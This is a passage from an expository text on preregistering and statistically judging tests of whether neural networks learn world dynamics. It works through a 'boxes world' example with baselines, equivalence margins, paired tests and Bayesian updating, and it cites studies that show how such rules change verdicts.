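| Cases under changed rules | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A claim about the training support is precise only if it names the policies that produced the data. In its tests, the Intervention Gap study similarly separated states that a trained policy visits from states reached with random actions. But a claim about the training support may soon stop being useful if the model is meant to improve an agent's decisions. An agent that uses the model to choose better actions will behave differently from the agents in the training data, and may therefore leave the support.

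## Writing the conditions down before the test

When a model fails on locked doors, an evaluator can always reply that the claim never covered them. The reply is fair only if that limit was recorded before the test. Researchers call such a record a preregistration. In the procedure that *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes, researchers enter their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public website that time-stamps the entry, follow the plan as closely as possible, and report any departures. The practice comes from clinical trials, but *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites workshops on it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. For a claim about dynamics, the most important entries are the weakening conditions.

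### Choices that can change a result

Most tests leave the evaluator several reasonable choices of baseline, data split, layer and threshold. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can produce a finding by picking the options that favor it. Suppose a network correctly locates 62% of the objects that moved. That is about 29 points better than guessing at random among the three other places, but only 4 points better than always answering with the last location the text gives for the object, which is right 58% of the time. The evaluator could truthfully publish only the 29-point lead.

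In *Before the Choice* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a language model's activations to look for representations of what lies ahead. Their registered claim required the probe to beat four baselines on 293 pairs of situations, where an answer counted only if it was right for both members of a pair. The probe scored 2.0%, below the chance level of about 2.8%. It beat one baseline, which scored zero, so someone free to choose that comparison afterwards could have reported a success. But the probe also had to beat a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice, which scored 19.5%, so the claim failed.

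Choosing the layer after seeing the results has a similar effect. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, running it on 20 independent layers gives at least one false positive about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The layers of one network resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that researchers state in advance which settings they will search, or how they will select among them. For a probe, the evaluator could commit in the entry to picking the layer with the highest accuracy on development texts and using only that layer on the test texts.

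Test data also become less useful each time someone learns from them. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested its second model on a split it had already used to test its first. An amendment to the registration disclosed this, along with three design choices for the second model that drew on the first model's test results. A stricter approach is to score the test data only once, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) did after fixing every setting on development data and writing replacement text for each claim that might fail. Nine of its 13 predicted outcomes occurred exactly as specified.

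A registration also needs a trustworthy date. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists websites that provide one, such as the Open Science Framework. Some researchers instead publish a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits it. A hash shows that the file is unaltered, but not when its author wrote it or whether the author had already run the test. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) acknowledges this weakness, calling its own hashed record self-attested. Its one externally dated record came before grading but after some of the model outputs existed.

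### A registration for the boxes world

One example is a network trained on texts that all follow a single template. In the texts, one person tidies the objects into Box 3, and some of the instructions don't fit the situation. Nobody in the training texts puts the key into a box, moves the coin or removes the watch.

| Entry | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network predicts where every object is after any sequence of up to ten instructions |
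| Scope | This version of the network, three boxes, four objects, plain English, any policy |
| Questions | 400 about objects that moved and 400 about objects that didn't, each about a different text |
| Main baseline | The last-location rule |
| Margin | 5 percentage points |
| Leakage | Delete any test text that also appears in the training data |
| Gates | A program with the correct rules scores 100%; the leakage test flags a network built to copy destinations; the network answers at least 95% of comprehension questions in each template |
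| Missing answers | An answer that names no location counts as wrong |

If a gate fails, the tests that depend on it get no verdict. The remaining entries state which result would weaken which claim.

| Test | Weakening condition | Claim that loses support |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that moved | The network ties with the main baseline | Prediction |
| Objects that didn't move | Accuracy is below 90% | Prediction |
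| Instructions that don't fit the situation | The answer follows the instruction anyway in more than 10% of cases | Prediction and action |
| Pairs of texts that differ only in the last instruction, one of which the tidy person never gives in that situation | The network gets both texts right no more often than the main baseline, within the margin | Action |
| Five new templates by different writers | The lead over the baseline shrinks by more than 10 points | Transfer to new wording |
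| The three pairings missing from training | Accuracy is more than 10 points lower than on familiar pairings | Transfer to new combinations |
| Random instructions, and a person who empties boxes | The lead over the baseline shrinks by more than 10 points | Transfer to new policies |
| A probe for each object's location, at a fixed layer | Accuracy is within 5 points of the same probe's accuracy on an untrained network | Encoding |

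Each limit applies to the whole confidence interval, so a network that scores 89% on the unmoved objects hasn't necessarily failed. A network passes or fails the transfer tests only if it first beats the baseline in its training template, because otherwise it has no advantage over the baseline that could disappear in transfer.

If the eight tests were independent and each wrongly reported a failure 5% of the time, a network that deserved to pass them all would still fail at least one about 34% of the time. The Holm procedure, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* applies to its five main hypotheses, limits this risk to 5%. It compares the smallest of the eight p-values with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

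The evaluator should also say what may still change. The registration for one study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) fixed the prompts, the scoring and the denominators. It allowed one change of hardware and driver before the replication began, and required the run to stop at any later change.

Other environments need different baselines. For a simulated pendulum, *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) compares a trained world model with one that has only memorised trajectories, and places each model's score on a scale between a floor and a ceiling.

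### Why a four-point lead settles nothing

On the 400 objects that moved, the network is right 62% of the time and the last-location rule 58%. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.58 × 0.42/400) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2.8 to 10.8 points.

The registration needs a rule for reading this interval. Here, the network has an advantage if the whole 95% interval is above 5 points, and it ties with the baseline if the whole of the narrower 90% interval lies between −5 and 5 points. Any other result is unresolved. The 90% interval runs from about −1.7 to 9.7, so this result is unresolved.

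Such a result doesn't show that the network "matches" the baseline, although people often describe it that way because the network isn't significantly better. The data are compatible with no lead at all and with a lead of 10 points. In a small test of 40 questions, even a 20-point lead would not be significant, so very different predictors would seem to match. The registration for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) rules out this interpretation: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

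To show a tie, the evaluator has to reject, in both directions, the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as the margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that doing this at the 5% level is the same as finding the whole 90% interval inside the margin. It recommends publishing both the interval and the margin, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the margin.

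The conclusion of an equivalence test can depend entirely on the margin, so an evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can choose the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models with different internal routing. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the models' loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03.

There is no standard way to set a margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used twice a tolerance measured in its own data, while *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points and repeated the analysis with 3 and 7. In the boxes world, the margin can be compared with the lead of a program that follows the correct rules. That program would beat the last-location rule by 42 points, so a network that scores within 5 points of the last-location rule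 has achieved at most about 12% of the available improvement.

Paired scoring makes the comparison more precise. The network and the baseline answered the same questions, so the ones that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. Suppose the network alone was right on b questions and the baseline alone on c, out of n. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

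√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If b = 40 and c = 24, the difference is still 4 points, but the standard error falls to about 2.0 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9. The network is very likely better than the baseline, but the lead could be too small to matter, so the verdict is still unresolved. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) makes the same distinction in a registered prediction about how much reasoning instructions lower a model's accuracy. A drop of less than three points counts as a failure of the theory even if the data clearly show a real drop.

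Pairing couldn't have established a tie with these scores either. A 4-point lead requires at least 16 questions on which the network alone was right, and even if the two disagreed on nothing else, the 90% interval would reach 5.6 points. The evaluator needs more questions, and can work out how many in advance. If the two were equally accurate and disagreed on 16% of questions, showing a tie with 90% probability would take about 690 paired questions, or about 2,080 questions for each predictor in separate samples. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) does this kind of calculation for learned world models, finding the smallest sample that gives its test 90% power at each registered margin.

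Paired tests are possible only if the evaluator keeps both answers to every question and can match them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the individual results for each condition but didn't link them across conditions, so it couldn't use paired tests.

The standard error also assumes the questions are independent, so the registration uses a different text for each one. If the evaluator had instead asked ten questions about each of 40 texts, and the paired differences within a text had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The interval of 0.1 to 7.9 would then widen to about −2.5 to 10.5.

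### How far a failure should lower confidence

Suppose someone starts with a confidence of 0.6 that the network has learned how instructions change the boxes. They think a tie has a probability of 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. After a tie, their confidence should be

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.13.

The same calculation works for the other verdicts, with illustrative probabilities.

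| Verdict | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Unresolved | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Tie | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The 4-point lead is unresolved, so it should lower their confidence only from 0.60 to 0.53. The effect of a tie depends heavily on the 0.05 probability given to a tie if the network has the right dynamics. Someone who thought such a network might often tie for other reasons, such as trouble with the answer format, could put that probability at 0.25, and a tie would then leave their confidence at 0.43. It is better to have this disagreement before the test, when it can still improve the gate.

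Several failures are weaker evidence against a claim than they seem if they share a cause. The tie was ten times as likely if the claim was false as if it was true. Suppose the network ties again on another 400 questions from the same program. Multiplying by ten again would reduce confidence in the claim to about 1.5%, but that is correct only if the ties are independent once we know whether the claim is true. A mistake in the program that reads the answers would produce both ties. If the probability of a second tie after the first is 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it is false, confidence falls only to about 9%. Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, as part of a framework that nobody has yet validated, that repeated measurements from one pipeline are not independent evidence just because there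 are many of them.

### Two predictions that failed

In a small 2026 project, one person registered three predictions about what networks represent, and two failed. The author published the work online without peer review and relied heavily on an AI assistant to write the code, so the numbers are tentative. The project trained small transformers on seven kinds of sequence, including Othello games, Bach's music and flight records. The hypothesis was that a network's activations contain a feature exactly when the network needs that feature to predict the next symbol. The author measured this by the difference between a probe's accuracy on the trained network and on an untrained one.

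For two of the seven domains, the author put numerical predictions in a public code repository before training the networks. In the first, the network predicted the next step of a path through a maze. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the hypothesis implied that the starting cell would be absent from the activations late in the path. The author predicted a gap of at most 0.10, but the measured gap was 0.152.

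The author then weakened the hypothesis to allow that a network may carry forward information from distinct positions in its input even if it doesn't need that information. The next test used records of requests to a web server. The revised hypothesis implied that the activations would contain the size category of the first request in a session, and this prediction succeeded, with a gap of 0.168. It also implied that they would not contain a running count of large responses, which the network would have to compute, but the gap for the count was 0.291. The count tends to rise through a session, so a probe could estimate it from position alone, but a gap of 0.220 remained after the author controlled for position. Both predictions of absence had therefore failed. The author acknowledges that the position control was not in the registration.

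These failures weaken a theory about what networks leave out. They are not evidence that the networks failed to learn the dynamics of mazes or web servers, since the activations held more information than the theory allowed. The author gives the remaining idea, that networks carry input information forward, about a 40% chance of passing the next serious test.

The project's shuffled-data controls are useful for testing claims about dynamics. For each domain, the author also trained networks on two shuffled versions of the data. The first shuffled the symbols within each sequence, which destroys their order but keeps the same symbols together. The second shuffled symbols across the whole dataset, which destroys both the order and the groupings. If a probe does almost as well on a network trained on the first version as on the original network, its success on the original comes mostly from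 which symbols occur, not from how one state leads to the next. Comparing the networks' scores on a prediction test also shows how demanding that test is.

| Share of valid next predictions | Original data | Shuffled within sequences | Shuffled across the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach: the next note is within seven semitones | 96% | 64% | 56% |
| Flights: the next values are physically plausible | 94.0% | 39.8% | 16.5% |
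| London: the next point is adjacent on the map | 99.7% | 0.06% | 0.006% |

The 96% for music is less impressive than the 94% for flights, because more than half of the musical predictions are valid even when the training data contain no musical order.

The experiment on the server records had no check of this kind. The author measured only perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a network is about the next symbol. Perplexity was between 1.54 and 1.58 for all three versions of the data, so it gives no sign that the network trained on the original records had learned anything from their order. This makes that network's registered results harder to interpret.

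### Rules for reaching a verdict

Even when a registration fixes every number, people can still disagree about what a result means. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to simulate charged particles and a shallow fluid, then tested them on physical constants that were absent from training. They adopted six rules for reaching verdicts and published a list of the times those rules changed or overturned a result.

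| Rule | What happened in the study |
|---|---|
| Fix the thresholds first, and let a program print the verdict from them | Two of nine new fits narrowly missed a limit. A draft explained the miss away as a software bug, and the researchers reversed this |
| Every diagnostic must catch a failure made on purpose | A check on heat and energy had to flag a system with doubled noise, and did |
| Count trained networks, not episodes | A broken control model got 32 of 32 episodes right |
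| Judge a model on changed physics only if it handles the original physics | The researchers withdrew a finding about larger networks because none of them had been competent in the original setting |
| Repeat every main result with ten networks and new data | A result from three networks failed when one model's reliability came out at 0.867, below the required 0.90 |
| Report a failure as a failure | A method had to pick the right form of physical law for at least 14 of 15 systems. It was right in 13 of 16 cases, with one system counted in two versions, and the researchers recorded a miss |

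The broken control shows how much the unit of counting matters. The model had to predict which way a particle would circulate after its charge changed sign. If the 32 episodes were independent coin tosses, a model that hadn't learned how charge affects direction would get them all right about once in 4 billion attempts. But if a trained network tends to send every particle the same way, the 32 episodes amount to a single toss, and it would get them all right half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore counted one result per trained network. The probability of ten out of ten networks being correct by chance is about 0.001. Vakalis likewise treats each complete group of related situations as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

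Wang and colleagues still redesigned one of their tests partway through, after finding that it didn't distinguish numerical error from a wrong type of model. The redesign turned two failures into passes and initially made another test fail. They kept the results from both versions, so readers can judge whether the redesign was justified. One registered measure failed even for a model that had been given the correct physics, so the measure was at fault. They dropped it and recorded a failed registration.

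### Testing the audit on systems with known answers

An evaluator can find such faults earlier by running the whole procedure on artificial systems for which the right verdict is known. Vakalis did this before applying the three gates of the Intervention Gap study to any trained model. The study specified ten acceptance cases in advance, including these:

| Artificial system | What the audit has to do |
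|---|---|
| The state is present, but the dynamics are wrong | Blame the predicted change, not the readout |
| The activations contain no information about the quantity | Report that the readout fails |
| The quantity changes slowly, so predicting no change gives small errors | Refuse to count this as successful dynamics |
| The activations are the same, but in rotated coordinates | Give the same verdict |
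| The data for fitting and testing overlap | Stop |

The other cases included a system with correct state and dynamics, one with shuffled actions and one with random outcomes. The audit judged all ten cases correctly. Vakalis notes that this validates the procedure and its stopping rules but does not show that any trained model is adequate. With only ten cases, an audit that misjudged a fifth of all such systems would still get every case right about 11% of the time, if the cases were a random sample. The cases also can't cover problems that nobody thought of.

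In the boxes world, the evaluator can check the tests with a few short programs. The first follows the correct rules and should get a verdict of "advantage". The second follows the last-location rule and should get a tie. The third follows the correct rules except that removed objects never return, so it should fail only on texts that put an object back. If the third program passes the full set of tests, the set needs more such texts before the evaluator runs it on the network.

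The test environment also needs a check. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on the TwoRoom navigation task, reports a success rate only if the test environment produces the same images as the training environment. The check compares the network's encodings of recorded images and newly rendered ones. The typical distance has to be below 1.0, and in the published runs it was at most 0.014. In an earlier phase, the researcher used a simplified environment in which the distance was 61.03, which made the planning results from three training runs worthless. The success rates alone would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

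### What registration can't fix

Registering a poor test in advance doesn't improve it. If an evaluator registers a comparison with random guessing and the model passes, the result is almost no evidence that the model captures the dynamics. Peer review of the plan could catch this before the experiment begins, but *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* points out that people use "preregistration" for both reviewed and unreviewed plans.

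A rule fixed in advance can also select for the effect being studied. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) studies sudden drops in success as tasks become harder. The researchers first ran a small pilot in each candidate environment. They kept only environments where, for both models in the pilot, success fell steadily and dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring levels. One environment qualified, and they ran the main experiments there. They stated the rule explicitly in the paper, but the experiments can't show how common such drops are, because the researchers chose the environment for having one.

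Exploratory work, however, needs freedom that preregistration would remove. For example, researchers found Othello-GPT's linear representation of the board only after trying the labels "mine" and "yours". *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* reports that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational research and the development of methods. It accepts that researchers may use preliminary experiments to form their ideas.

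Labels can keep registered tests separate from exploratory work. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looks for intermediate results in the activations of language models that solve arithmetic problems, and marks each analysis as registered, exploratory, a pilot, or planned after the main results but before its own result was known. One registered test found a gain of 6.4 points where the plan required 8.25, and was judged "unclear". Another was "unscorable" because, in a basic check, the probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. An exploratory comparison of problems that differ in a single detail gave a positive result. The researchers then registered the same comparison for a different model, and its success there is much stronger evidence than the exploratory result.

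Public tests also lose value with age, because developers may train later models on the registered templates and questions, deliberately or not. An embargo helps for a while, because the website records the plan's date but keeps its contents private until after the test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses a related problem, that evaluators can adjust a test to models they already know. It tried its method on 14 existing models, registered the data, settings and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026, and then applied them to six models released later. The researchers couldn't have tuned the analysis to those six, but developers can still train later models on the published data.

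Generated environments solve this better. In the boxes world, an evaluator can register the program that writes the texts and the rule for choosing its random seed, then generate new texts after the developers have frozen the network. The templates are harder to renew because people have to write them. The evaluator can commission several sets at the start, publish only their hashes, and use one set for each new generation of models.
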